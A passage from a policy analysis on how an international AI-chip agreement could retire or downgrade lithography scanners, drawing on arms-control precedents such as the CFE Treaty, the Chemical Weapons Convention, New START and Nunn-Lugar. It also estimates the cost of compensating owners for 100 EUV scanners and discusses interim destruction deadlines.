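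A state could convert up to 5.7% of the tank ceiling it had declared at signature, or 150 tanks if that was more, but never more than 750. With a ceiling of 10,000 tanks it could convert 570, and with a ceiling of 1,000 it could convert 150. So even if conversion had proved easy to reverse, no state could have recovered more than 750 tanks that way.

States could also put a few weapons on static display, up to 1% of their ceiling or eight items, whichever was greater. To prepare a tank for a museum, they could remove the engine and transmission and damage the mounts so that nobody could refit them, or they could fill the engine compartment with concrete or resin. A scanner agreement could make a similar exception for museums if the crew destroyed the optics first.

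### Chemical weapons plants that became ordinary factories

Conversion was much more common for chemical weapons plants. According to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), five states converted 23 of the 97 declared plants, and 13 states destroyed the other 74.

States need permission to convert each plant. OPCW rules require the owner to justify the request and explain how it will prevent a "standby" capability to make weapons. Inspectors visit within 90 days, and the Conference, where every member state has a seat, decides. If a member objects, the states concerned can negotiate for up to 90 days. Work cannot start until an agreement for that plant sets out its permitted uses and how inspectors will check them.

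The owner must also destroy all specialized equipment and remove any building features that an ordinary chemical plant would not have. Conversion therefore saves only the standard equipment and the ordinary parts of the buildings. Afterwards the plant may not make, process or use any chemical on the Convention's two strictest lists. It may make other highly toxic chemicals only if the Executive Council decides that they pose no risk to the Convention's aims.

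For ten years after the conversion, inspectors can enter at any time, examine everything and take samples, and the owner must report on the plant every year. The Executive Council then decides what monitoring should continue. The original members had to finish their conversions by 2003, but seven of the 23 plants were still under monitoring in about 2024, according to *Destruction*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

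The Convention's sequence would suit scanners well. Inspectors first confirm that the equipment that made a plant dangerous has been destroyed, and only then can the rest go into civilian use.

### Submarine launchers and bombers

The 1991 START Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union set stricter rules for submarines than for bombers. Under its *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1991), a state could stop missile tubes from counting toward the treaty's limits only by removing the submarine's whole missile section or cutting out the tubes together with the hull around them. To convert a bomber, the owner altered the weapons bays and external attachment joints so that they could not carry nuclear weapons, then parked the aircraft for up to 20 days for the other side to inspect.

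New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, made conversion cheaper. It let a state convert individual launch tubes without cutting up the submarine, either by making a tube too small for any of the state's missiles or by removing equipment needed for a launch. Russia had reportedly complained about the cost of the older procedures.

The United States chose to remove equipment from its missile submarines. It reportedly took the gas generators, which push a missile out, from four tubes on each of the 14 submarines and bolted the hatches shut. *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (Kristensen, 2018) reports that the navy deactivated 20 tubes within six months in 2017. The United States also converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

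TASS reported that in February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry objected that it could not confirm the conversion of the 56 launchers and 41 bombers. Its underlying complaint was that the United States could put the gas generators back. By 2021 Russia was accusing the United States of exceeding the treaty's limit on launchers and bombers by 101, according to The Business Standard's *Russia accuses US of exceeding limits imposed by New START*. That figure appears to be the 97 launchers and bombers plus four training silos.

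The United States replied that the treaty did not require conversion to be irreversible. It also said that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers and that Russia could inspect them (Bugos, 2023, *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). Russia was not persuaded and in February 2023 called the conversions a "material breach".

The American reading of the text was reasonable, but so was the Russian concern. Vaddi and Acton (2020), in *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*, concluded that the United States acted in good faith and would probably have raised the same objection in Russia's place. They noted that the United States had earlier converted all the missile tubes on four other submarines into cruise missile launchers, using a procedure that Russia accepted. They wanted the next treaty to require that procedure, including for the 56 disputed tubes. They considered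 the bomber conversions less serious and would have let them stand.

Inspections were central to the American case, and they stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume on its territory, and the following February it suspended the treaty. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), Russia then stopped sending notifications, including those about conversions, and the United States began withholding its own. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) noted. Russia now has no right to look inside the tubes, and satellite images cannot show whether a gas generator is back in place.

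Inspectors can check a limit on what physically fits more easily than they can check that a component is missing. START II, a 1993 treaty between the United States and Russia that never took effect, would have allowed each side to convert up to 90 silos built for its heaviest missiles, but only for missiles whose canisters were no more than 2.5 metres wide.

### Disabling and permanent downgrading

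Disabling a scanner stops it from working but leaves everything needed to restart it, which may take a key, a part from storage or a few weeks of alignment. The American submarine tubes were disabled in this sense. A permanently downgraded scanner still works, but regaining its former capability requires a major rebuild with parts that are hard to obtain.

No one appears to have published a downgrading procedure for scanners. The options below are inferences from how the machines work, and the times are guesses.

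The Chemical Weapons Convention let states temporarily use weapons plants to destroy weapons, but only if restarting production there would take at least as long as it would at a closed plant. A scanner agreement could use a stricter version of this test and count a converted scanner as retired only if restoring it would take at least as long as replacing the listed parts of a destroyed one.

Inspectors would need to confirm that the hardware had changed, rather than rely on a test print. A successful print would prove that a scanner can still produce fine lines, but a failed print would not prove that it cannot, because an operator could make a good scanner fail by setting the focus slightly wrong.

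### From immersion to dry operation

The simplest way to make an immersion scanner "dry" is to drain the water, but the machine then prints nothing useful. Numerical aperture depends on the material between the lens and the wafer:

NA = n sin θ

Here θ is the steepest angle at which light reaches the wafer, and n is the refractive index, about 1.44 for water at this wavelength and 1 for air. In air the NA cannot exceed 1, so in an immersion lens with an NA of 1.35, the light that carries the finest detail reflects back inside the lens. The remaining light forms a blurred image because the lens is designed for water. The owner could reverse this by refilling the water system and recalibrating the scanner, which might take days or weeks.

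To keep the scanner useful after destroying its immersion lens and removing the hood, the crew would have to install a dry lens with a matching illuminator. Good dry lenses have an NA of about 0.93, which gives a theoretical resolution limit of roughly 52 nanometres, compared with 36 for immersion. The converted scanner could still make chips of about the 65-nanometre class and older, and the less detailed layers of newer chips. To reverse the conversion, the owner would need another immersion lens, illuminator and hood, which could take years to obtain without help from ZEISS or Nikon.

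Even then, the scanner would keep its modern wafer stage, and a chipmaker could use multiple patterning to recover some of the lost resolution. Splitting a pattern across m masks lets the scanner print lines at most m times as dense. For lines 20 nanometres wide, an immersion scanner needs at least two masks (36 nm / 2 = 18 nm) and a dry one at least three (52 nm / 3 ≈ 17 nm). A determined government might accept the extra cost, so dry conversion alone would slow advanced production but not reliably prevent it.

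Inspectors would watch the destruction of the old immersion lens as they would for a scrapped scanner. On later visits, they could check the serial number of the dry lens and look for an immersion hood or new water pipes. The crew could also recut the lens mount so that an immersion lens no longer fit. A good machine shop could undo that, but the work would leave marks for inspectors to find.

The conversion also uses up a new lens and illuminator, so an owner might do better to scrap the old scanner and buy a dry one.

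### Less accurate wafer stages

Reducing a scanner's overlay accuracy would hinder advanced chipmaking more directly than worsening its lens, while leaving more ordinary production intact. When a scanner prints a layer in one exposure, a placement error shifts all the lines together and leaves the gaps between them unchanged, but when a chipmaker splits the layer between two masks, the error changes the gaps. An overlay error of 1 nanometre changes a 20-nanometre gap by 5%. An error of 6.5 nanometres, the figure for the Nikon scanner from 2007, changes it by about a third, which would ruin most chips.

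An immersion scanner with overlay that poor could probably still make 28-nanometre-class and older chips, because these need few or no split layers. Many of the chips in cars and industrial equipment are in this group.

A scanner's software can correct any error that repeats, which makes a permanent downgrade difficult. If a crew replaced the grid plates with inaccurate ones, engineers could print test wafers, map the errors and program the stage to compensate, perhaps within weeks. The downgrade therefore has to introduce errors that vary from one exposure to the next. One way is to install an older stage that measures its position with laser beams through open air, where small changes in temperature and pressure disturb the reading.

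Chipmakers can also partly work around poor overlay with self-aligned patterning. They coat the sides of printed lines with a thin film, remove the original lines and use the film as the pattern, which doubles the number of lines. The spacing then depends mostly on the width of the printed lines and the thickness of the film. Chipmakers still need further exposures to cut the lines into circuits, and those exposures have to align with the lines.

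To reverse the downgrade, the owner would need modern stages and grid plates and would have to recalibrate the whole machine. That might take months with salvaged parts and years without them. Inspectors would have to see the original stages and grid plates destroyed, then check from time to time that the downgraded ones were still in place. How well this would work is less certain than for the lens, because nobody has publicly tested how far good software can improve a bad stage.

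### Removing the optics or the light source

A scanner without projection optics can't print anything. Its owner could still use it to train technicians or test stages, and an EUV source could still provide light for experiments on photosensitive films. If the optics are in storage, the scanner is only disabled, and refitting them might take the maker weeks and outsiders months. Inspectors could seal the store, but the owner could break the seals after leaving the agreement, which is the same problem as with the submarine tubes. If the crew destroys the optics, the owner no longer has a working scanner and has met the narrowest of the destruction rules.

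Removing the light source is weaker still. For an immersion scanner, Cymer or Gigaphoton could supply another laser, and a technician could probably have it running within weeks. An EUV source is much harder to find, unless the state has kept other EUV scanners of either type. A state could also install a weak source of its own, such as the 15-watt one Langdao unveiled, if it could adapt that source to the scanner. Inspectors could confirm in a few minutes that a source was missing, but they would have to keep coming back.

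### Software locks

A software lock could let a scanner work normally for approved products and block all others. It might accept only registered masks, limit the number of wafers per month, or require a new authorisation code every few weeks. The scanner would keep most of its civilian value, and the parties could loosen the lock if they later decided more production was safe.

It is hard to design a scanner lock that blocks AI processors but allows other advanced chips. A lock could limit the area the scanner prints in each exposure, since the largest AI processors fill nearly all of the normal area. But chipmakers can build a large processor from several smaller chips in one package, and many already do. Allowing only registered masks would work better, provided inspectors could check what was on them and the owner could not copy a label onto a different mask.

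Anyone with the key could remove a software lock in minutes. Without it, the owner would have to break the protection, restore an older copy of the software or write a replacement. That could take days if the protection had a flaw, or years if it did not. AI tools that find software vulnerabilities have made the shorter times more likely. Inspectors could compare the installed software with an approved copy, but the owner could switch versions after the inspection unless a tamper-resistant device kept a record. A lock is therefore a way to monitor a scanner that stays in use, and it should not count as retirement.

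### The reported remote shutdown

ASML may already be able to disable its EUV scanners remotely. In May 2024, unnamed people told reporters that American officials had privately asked what would happen to TSMC's scanners if China invaded Taiwan, according to the Bangkok Post. When the Dutch government raised the threat with ASML, the company reportedly reassured officials that it could shut the machines down remotely. The Dutch government had also simulated an invasion to assess the risks. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

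TNW's *Chip wars* (2024), which summarises the original Bloomberg report, calls it uncertain whether ASML has this power. It is plausible, since ASML supplies and regularly updates the control software. But the reports do not explain whether a shutdown would damage anything, how long it would last, or whether a skilled team could get around it. There is no public record of ASML using this power on a customer.

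A software-only shutdown disables the scanner, but ASML could presumably restart it within hours or days. Outsiders might need anywhere from weeks to years to do so, and maintenance might be a larger problem for them. The Bangkok Post's sources said that EUV scanners soon stop working without ASML's spare parts, though some customers already do part of the routine maintenance themselves.

Inspectors could see that a scanner was off and check its logs, but they could not, without examining ASML's code, rule out a hidden way to restart it. A treaty that relied on the shutdown would also give one company, and the government that regulates it, control over other countries' chip production. China would be unlikely to accept that for its ASML immersion scanners, and the shutdown would not affect scanners made in Shanghai.

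Remote shutdown would be more useful as a backup for scanners that stay in operation. If a state expelled the inspectors, ASML could stop the machines while the other parties decided what to do. But a state that planned to leave the agreement would probably disconnect the scanners from the network first, so the command would never arrive. An expiring code would solve this, because the scanner would stop unless it received a new one. It would also stop during an ordinary network failure, so the parties would have to allow a grace period, perhaps a week or two.

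### Which changes could replace destruction

| Change | Use that remains | What it takes to reverse | Inspectors' main check | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drain an immersion scanner | None | Water and recalibration; days to weeks | Seals on the water supply | Disabling |
| Destroy the immersion lens and fit a dry one | About 65-nanometre class and older | Immersion lens, illuminator and hood; years without a supplier | Watch the destruction, then check the new lens | Permanent, but multiple patterning still works |
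| Destroy the modern stages and fit older ones | About 28-nanometre class and older | Stages, grid plates and recalibration; months to years | Watch the destruction, then check the older stages | Probably permanent |
| Store the optics | Training and tests | Refitting and alignment; weeks to months | Seals on the store | Disabling |
| Remove the light source | Training and tests | Another source; weeks for immersion, possibly years for EUV | Repeated visits | Disabling |
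| Lock the software | Approved production | A key, an older copy or new software; minutes to years | Compare the software | Disabling |
| Shut down remotely | None | A restart by ASML in hours or days; unknown for others | Visits and logs | Disabling |

The best candidate is an immersion scanner refitted with a dry lens and an older stage. It could still make many simple chips, but its owner would have to replace two of the hardest modules before it could make the others. Each change also makes up for a weakness in the other, because the older stage hampers multiple patterning and the dry lens coarsens the lines that self-aligned patterning starts from.

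The parties should still cap the number of conversions, because a state that learned to make the missing parts could restore all the converted scanners. A factory that made enough lenses and stages for five scanners a year could restore 40 in eight years. The state could instead put those parts into five new scanners a year, so the converted scanners would mainly save it from building the other modules. A low cap makes sense where the state makes those modules slowly, because a nearly complete machine is worth most there.

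Other rules could come from older treaties. An owner that abandoned a conversion would have to destroy the scanner, as under the CFE Treaty. Inspectors would have access at any time, as they do at converted chemical plants, but their access would last for as long as the scanner exists instead of ten years.

EUV scanners are much harder to downgrade because their light has such a short wavelength. By the Rayleigh formula, the NA of a standard EUV scanner would have to fall from 0.33 to about 0.09 for its resolution to be as poor as an immersion scanner's. Nobody makes production optics like that, and a chipmaker would have little reason to run such an expensive machine for that result. A few research institutes might want scanners with special optics that exposed an area less than a millimetre across, which would be enough for experiments but useless for making processors. For the other EUV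 scanners that an agreement retired, the only practical options would be destruction and sealed storage.

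## Paying owners and states to destroy scanners

Owners could convert few EUV scanners to other work, so they would have to scrap or store most retired ones and would expect payment. Governments have paid for disarmament, but mostly for weapons their owners no longer wanted. Buying out companies that want to keep their machines costs more and creates different incentives.

### American money for Soviet weapons

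In late 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Their law grew into the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The program helped Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan transport, store and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Over two decades it paid for the elimination of more than 900 intercontinental missiles and about 155 bombers.

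Little of this money reached the four governments as cash. The Pentagon hired contractors, many of them American, and supplied equipment such as cranes and cutting tools. American officials had the right to check how the recipients used the equipment. For some later work, such as scrapping missile submarines, the Pentagon signed fixed-price contracts with Russian shipyards and paid them as they completed agreed stages.

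The law also required the president to certify, as a condition of the aid, that each recipient was committed to spending substantial sums of its own, helping the United States verify the destruction, and not reusing components from destroyed nuclear weapons in new ones.

An owner paid to destroy a scanner could still get a better offer from someone who wants to use it. Ukraine was scrapping its strategic bombers with American money when, in 1999, it agreed to give Russia eight Tu-160s, three Tu-95s and several hundred cruise missiles to settle $285 million of gas debt. The American money covered only the cost of dismantling, which was not enough to keep Ukraine from giving the bombers to a country that wanted to fly them.

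### A rocket-fuel plant that never ran

Dismantled Russian missiles left behind large amounts of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, and amyl, the oxidizer that burns with it. In April 1995 the Pentagon gave the American company Thiokol a contract for equipment to turn 30,000 tonnes of heptyl into industrial solvent at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The equipment was ready for testing in January 2002. The next month, Russia told the Pentagon that it had used the heptyl and amyl in its commercial space program.

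The United States had spent $95.5 million on facilities for the two liquids, and maintaining the idle heptyl plant cost about $197,000 more each month. American auditors advised the Pentagon to get a written commitment from Russia to hand over whatever a new plant was meant to destroy. They also wanted stronger inspection rights and an agreement on remedies if Russia failed to deliver.

*Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the combined cost of this failure and another at almost $200 million. The other was a plant in Russia for disposing of solid-fuel rocket motors. It met local opposition and never opened. GAO found that the Pentagon had managed the program better since 2003.

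The heptyl project's failure was mainly wasted money, since the fuel did leave Russia's military stocks. A scanner program could waste money in the same way if it built a central destruction site before owners had committed specific machines to it. Each contract should list the scanners by serial number.

### The Shchuch'ye chemical weapons plant

The largest project of this kind was at Shchuch'ye, near the southern Urals, where the United States helped Russia build a plant to destroy nerve-agent shells. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) warned early on that American efforts there and at a nuclear storage site might cost more and achieve less than planned.

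The cost rose, as the warning had predicted. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2006) reported that the estimate had grown from about $750 million to more than $1 billion, for a plant that would destroy about 14% of Russia's stockpile. The opening had slipped from 2006 to 2009, partly because Congress blocked construction money for two years. GAO also found the Pentagon's cost and schedule data unreliable, so officials could not be sure how much more the plant would need.

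The plant began destroying weapons in 2009 and finished in 2015. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents, so the plant's share was roughly 5,600 tonnes, and the American contribution came to about $180,000 a tonne. Russia and other donors also paid. Shchuch'ye was slow and over budget, but it served its purpose, unlike the fuel plant.

Scanners would be easier to audit than a half-built chemical plant, which is hard to value. Inspectors can count destroyed scanners one by one.

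### When the possessor pays

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to pay for destroying its own weapons and production plants. The state must also pay for inspectors to verify the work, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. American help at Shchuch'ye was therefore voluntary. The rule avoids rewarding a state for having built weapons and gives the state managing the work a reason to control costs.

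That reason is not always strong enough. According to GAO's 1995 testimony *Issues Related to DOD's Management*, the estimated cost of destroying the American stockpile had risen from $1.7 billion to $11.9 billion, and the target date had slipped from 1994 to 2004. The Army had spent about $2 billion and destroyed 2% of the stockpile. The United States could afford the overrun, but a poorer state might have stopped or asked for looser rules, as Ukraine did with its tanks.

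The moral case for applying the rule to scanners is weaker, because chipmakers bought them legally to make ordinary products. Governments could still apply it among themselves, with each compensating its own companies. Taiwan and South Korea would then face some of the largest bills, since TSMC and Samsung own so many of the world's EUV scanners. Both governments would probably refuse unless others shared the cost.

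### Uranium that paid for itself

One disarmament program largely paid for itself because the material had a commercial use. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, to the level that power stations use and shipped it to USEC, an American company that sold it as reactor fuel. For much of the period up to the last delivery in 2013, this fuel generated around a tenth of American electricity.

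Russia earned about $17 billion, or $34,000 for each kilogram of weapons uranium. It was paid only on delivery of the diluted uranium, and American monitors could check the process at Russian plants. In 1998 deliveries stalled in a dispute over the market value of the natural uranium involved, and Congress provided $325 million to help settle it.

Diluting the uranium made it useless for weapons but preserved most of its commercial value. No comparable method exists for an EUV scanner. If crews reduced a 180-tonne machine to scrap worth €2 a kilogram, the owner would get €360,000. The owner could earn more by selling the laser and other unlisted parts, to the extent the agreement allowed salvage.

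### Why scanners cost more to give up

The Soviet weapons were mostly a burden to their owners, so the main expense was disposing of them safely. Destroying scanners is expensive mainly because their owners give up production. Most EUV scanners belong to a few companies, including TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel and Micron, which use them to make some of the world's most profitable products.

Destroying a scanner can cost its owner much more than the price of a new one, because other equipment also depends on it. The machines that coat, etch, clean and measure wafers together cost several times as much as the scanners. If a factory can no longer print EUV layers, these machines sit idle or have to be used for simpler chips.

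ASML would lose income too. Services and upgrades for existing machines brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. Governments often leave suppliers to bear such losses, and an agreement might do the same. But carrying it out would require ASML's records and engineers, and a company facing large losses could ask for a lot in return.

### Germany's coal-plant auctions

Germany has paid private owners to retire equipment that still worked. Under a 2020 law, it held auctions in which owners of hard-coal and small lignite power stations named the payment they would accept to stop burning coal. Winners received what they had bid, up to a legal maximum. When owners offered more capacity than the government wanted, the regulator favoured the bids that would avoid the most carbon dioxide per euro.

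The first auction drew strong competition. The regulator asked for 4,000 megawatts and accepted 11 bids totalling 4,788 megawatts, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). Enerdata's *Germany awards 4.8 GW of contracts for early coal-fired plant closure* reports an average payment of €66,259 per megawatt, below the €165,000 maximum, and a total of €317 million.

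Some of the winning plants were nearly new. Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg had opened only five years earlier, as S&P Global noted. Even at the highest winning bid, €150,000 per megawatt, its 1,600 megawatts would have earned €240 million, less than a tenth of the roughly €3 billion the plant had cost. Vattenfall accepted because rising carbon costs had left the plant with poor prospects.

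Prices rose when fewer owners took part. The third auction attracted too few bids, so even those at that year's maximum of €155,000 won. The average was €102,799, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). In the last auction, owners offered only 280 of the 542 megawatts wanted. The government would make up such shortfalls by ordering the oldest remaining plants to stop burning coal without compensation, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). The seven auctions covered about 10.7 gigawatts in total, according to Clean Energy Wire.

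The threat of closure without compensation gave owners a reason to bid while money was available. A scanner auction would need a similar threat, because TSMC has no reason to retire a profitable machine cheaply if it can decline.

The German auctions paid owners to stop burning coal but did not require them to demolish their plants. Uniper's Heyden plant won in the first round, but the regulator kept it in reserve, and it returned to the market in 2022 when Russia cut gas supplies. That was useful in an energy crisis, but the parties to a scanner agreement would be paying to prevent retired machines from returning to use.

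### Current prices

ASML does not publish a price list. Its EUV sales in 2025 were €11.6 billion, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, or an average of €242 million for each of the 48 scanners. Four of these were high-NA machines, which cost more than €350 million each, compared with €100–120 million for early EUV models, according to Shilov (2026) in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*. If the high-NA machines cost €350 million each, the standard ones would average about €232 million.

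Other figures are a little higher. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, put the price of a high-end machine at €250 million in Reuters' *ASML says it may not achieve 2026 growth* (2025). A news report from April 2026, reposted on the forum SemiWiki, put it at up to $300 million. High-NA scanners can cost up to $400 million, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026).

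Prices are likely to rise. Dassen told analysts in July that customers were getting more value from the machines and that ASML wanted a share of that value, as Bits&Chips' *ASML raises tool prices on soaring chip ASPs* reports. TSMC was reportedly resisting the increases. The estimate below uses €250 million for a new standard scanner, which may soon be too low.

### An estimate for 100 EUV scanners

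Suppose an agreement retires 100 standard EUV scanners that are four years old, roughly the average age worldwide. ASML's main model four years ago, the NXE:3600D, prints 160 wafers an hour, compared with 220 for the current one. No government or company appears to have published an estimate like this, and several of the inputs are guesses.

Replacement cost is the simplest to calculate. At €250 million each, 100 new scanners cost €25 billion. But this overpays the owner, who would get a faster machine with more years left in it.

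Depreciated value corrects for both:

V = P × (1 − a/L) × (q₁/q₂)

If a new scanner costs €250 million, an old one with 80% of its 20-year working life left and 73% of the new model's hourly output is worth about €145 million (€250 million × 0.8 × 0.73). One hundred of these old scanners would be worth about €14.5 billion.

Company accounts would show a much lower value. If a scanner cost €150 million and its owner writes it off over five years, as some chipmakers do, its book value after four years is €30 million, or €3 billion for all 100 scanners. The parties should not use this figure, because the machine could work for another 16 years and buyers are waiting for new ones.

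Lost profit is much larger. A scanner of this age that runs half the hours in a year supports about 35,000 finished wafers with 20 EUV layers each. If the owner loses €10,000 per wafer, after subtracting the materials and energy it no longer needs, it loses €350 million a year. A new scanner would earn back its price in months at that rate, but most of this profit depends on the factory's other equipment.

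Money lost in later years counts for less today. The present value of a loss of Π a year for T years, at a discount rate of r, is:

PV = Π × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ) / r

Over five years at 10%, the loss comes to about €1.33 billion per scanner and €133 billion for 100. This estimate is probably too high, because owners would move some work to their remaining scanners and a shortage would let them charge more for the chips they could still make.

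The agreement might also ban much of the production that owners would lose by destroying their scanners. If it banned three quarters of that production, owners would lose the income from it even if they kept the machines. Destroying the scanners would then cost them only the remaining quarter, about €33 billion. Companies would argue that they should be compensated for the ban too, but that claim would be separate from payment for the scanners' destruction.

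Destroying the machines would be cheap by comparison. The crews, inspectors, waste treatment and disruption to the factory might cost €5 million per scanner, or €0.5 billion in all. That figure is a guess, but even four times that amount would be less than a tenth of the price of new scanners.

| Basis for payment | Payment for 100 scanners | Total with destruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value in company accounts | €3 billion | €3.5 billion |
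| Depreciated value | €14.5 billion | €15 billion |
| New replacements | €25 billion | €25.5 billion |
| Five years of lost profit, with most production already banned | €33 billion | €34 billion |
| Five years of lost profit, with no ban | €133 billion | €133 billion |

Adding the payments together would count the same loss more than once, because a scanner's value already reflects the profit a buyer expects from it. A total of €15 billion to €35 billion seems defensible if the agreement also restricts AI chips. For comparison, ASML's total sales in 2025 were €32.7 billion.

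The total compensation depends less on the scanners' age than on whether owners are paid for lost profit. If the scanners were eight years old instead of four, with the same output, their depreciated value would fall from €14.5 billion to about €11 billion. Compensating owners for banned production would add about €100 billion, so the parties should decide whether to do so before they negotiate the price of individual machines.

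### Fixed payments

The parties could offer every owner the same amount per scanner. This is quick and easy to audit, but at €145 million per scanner, owners would hand in their oldest and least reliable machines and keep the rest.

Paying for capacity would help. An agreement could pay a set amount for each wafer per hour that a scanner can print, measured in a test before shutdown. *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* (Shilov, 2026) describes ASML's existing pricing model as based on productivity, so the industry is used to the idea. Owners might tune up their machines just before the test, so inspectors should compare the result with earlier production records.

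Owners could also spend a generous payment on new scanners. At current prices, €15 billion would buy 60. Because the new model is faster, those 60 would print as many wafers as about 82 of the destroyed ones. Compensation therefore makes sense only with a limit on new scanners. It should also exclude machines ordered after the negotiations began, or companies might buy scanners to be paid for destroying them.

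### Auctions

An auction could reveal which owners need their scanners least. It should rank bids by price per unit of capacity removed, much as Germany's auctions for closing coal plants took account of carbon dioxide emissions. Suppose one owner asks €100 million for a scanner that prints 125 wafers an hour, and another asks €154 million for one that prints 220. The first bid comes to €0.80 million per wafer per hour and the second to €0.70 million, so the second would rank higher.

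The auction's weak point is limited competition. Germany ran short of bids even with dozens of plants and many owners. A handful of companies own nearly all EUV scanners and could easily guess each other's bids. Each would also prefer its rivals to retire machines first, since the companies still operating scanners could raise their prices. The auction would need a maximum price and a compulsory quota to cover any shortfall.

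The price of scanners also depends on timing. Reuters reports that ASML's EUV capacity is nearly fully booked through the end of 2027, and owners who cannot buy another scanner will ask much more for the ones they have. An auction held after a fall in chip demand could cost far less, but the parties to an agreement prompted by fear of AI probably could not wait for demand to fall.

### A shared fund

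States could pool money to compensate owners in any country. This would spare Taiwan and South Korea from paying most of the compensation for an agreement meant to protect everyone. But each state benefits from the destruction whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to pay late or too little. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring full payment into the fund before the agreement takes effect.

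The chipmakers that keep their scanners could also contribute, since a shortage would raise their profits. If 250 EUV scanners remained in use, each supporting 35,000 wafers a year, a levy of €500 per wafer would raise about €4.4 billion annually. That would cover a €15 billion program in about three and a half years. Someone would have to lend the money upfront, because owners will not destroy their scanners on the promise of a future levy.

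Payments between rivals would be harder to agree on. The United States paid to dismantle weapons in Russia when Russia was poor and the two countries were on unusually good terms. Today, Congress seems very unlikely to send billions to Chinese chipmakers, or Beijing to pay American ones. A fund might therefore work better among allies, with China compensating its own companies.

### Payment on certified destruction

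Under this rule, an owner gets paid only after inspectors certify that the listed parts are gone. It would have kept the United States from paying for a fuel plant that had no fuel. But the owner has to stop production and destroy a valuable machine before receiving anything, and has to trust that the payer will not delay certification to save money.

An independent bank or international body could hold the full payment from the start and release it in stages, for instance 10% when inspectors seal the scanner, another 10% when production stops, and the rest after certification. The inspectors should not work for whoever keeps any money that isn't paid out.

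Holding back most of the payment also discourages cheating. Suppose an owner can secretly sell a set of working mirrors for B and present decoys in their place. If inspectors expose the decoys with probability p, the owner loses the payment F and also pays a penalty X. On average, honesty pays better when:

p × (F + X) > B

With a payment of €145 million, no penalty and a 68% chance of exposure, cheating is profitable only if someone offers more than about €99 million for the mirrors. A penalty of another €145 million would double that threshold to almost €200 million. This simplified calculation assumes the owner receives the whole payment at the end. Paying any of it earlier would weaken the deterrent unless the owner had to return that money if caught.

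This arithmetic should influence a company that cares about money, but it is a poor guide to how a government that wants a secret supply of AI chips would act. Such a government might value one hidden set of mirrors at far more than €200 million, and could order a company it controls to keep them.

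## The pace of destruction and the time needed to rebuild

A crew might destroy one scanner in a few days, but destroying several hundred would take years. During that time, a state that has already scrapped half its machines is vulnerable if its rival stops destroying its own. The CFE Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention all used interim deadlines to limit this risk. The deadlines worked fairly well for declared equipment, but not for equipment that a state had moved away before counting began.

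### Interim deadlines in the three treaties

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* gave each state 40 months from entry into force to finish its reductions, with at least 25% complete within 16 months and 60% within 28. These percentages applied separately to tanks, artillery and each other category, so no state could scrap its old artillery first and keep all its tanks until the end.

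The Warsaw Pact had more tanks than NATO, so it had to destroy more in every phase. The table starts from the 1990 holdings in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years* and assumes that every state destroyed only the minimum required.

| Months after entry into force | Warsaw Pact tanks | NATO tanks | Warsaw Pact lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33,191 | 25,091 | 8,100 |
| 16 | 29,893 | 23,604 | 6,289 |
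| 28 | 25,276 | 21,522 | 3,754 |
| 40 | 20,000 | 19,142 | 858 |

For the first 120 days, while inspectors checked the declared inventories, each state could use only two destruction sites at once, and after that it could use 20. The slow start also gave crews and inspectors time to learn.

Some states missed their targets, including Belarus, which ran short of money, postponed its reductions and was still behind in November 1995. The former Warsaw Pact states met their ceilings as a group anyway, according to the Federation of American Scientists. NATO members avoided much of the destruction by passing weapons to each other. The United States gave allies 1,994 tanks and had contractors destroy only 639, all of them old M-47s. If a scanner agreement allowed similar transfers, a state could send its surplus machines to an ally, which could then scrap older, slower ones. The number of scanners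 would fall as planned, but their total output would fall by much less.

The INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1987) limited each side to intermediate-range missiles able to carry no more than 200 warheads after 29 months, and to none after three years. An SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could keep at most 66 of them, while the United States could keep 200 of its single-warhead missiles. Both sides had the same warhead limit for the last seven months, when each had little left to bargain with. Neither could increase the share of ballistic missiles in its remaining force, presumably because they reach their targets much faster than cruise missiles.

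Both sides had to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months. They had to move the deployed ones to elimination sites within 90 days and store them at least 1,000 kilometres from their launchers. A state that changed its mind would have had to bring missiles and launchers back together before it could use them. Scanners awaiting destruction could be stored in the same way, with the optics under seal in one place and the stages in another, provided inspectors kept track of both.

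The Chemical Weapons Convention compared production plants by capacity, measured in tonnes of chemical agent a year. States that made the most dangerous agents had ten years to destroy their plants, divided into three periods: years 2 to 5, 6 to 8, and 9 to 10. Under the principle that OPCW rules call "levelling out", they were to agree on a capacity level for the end of year 8 and destroy everything above it in two equal steps.

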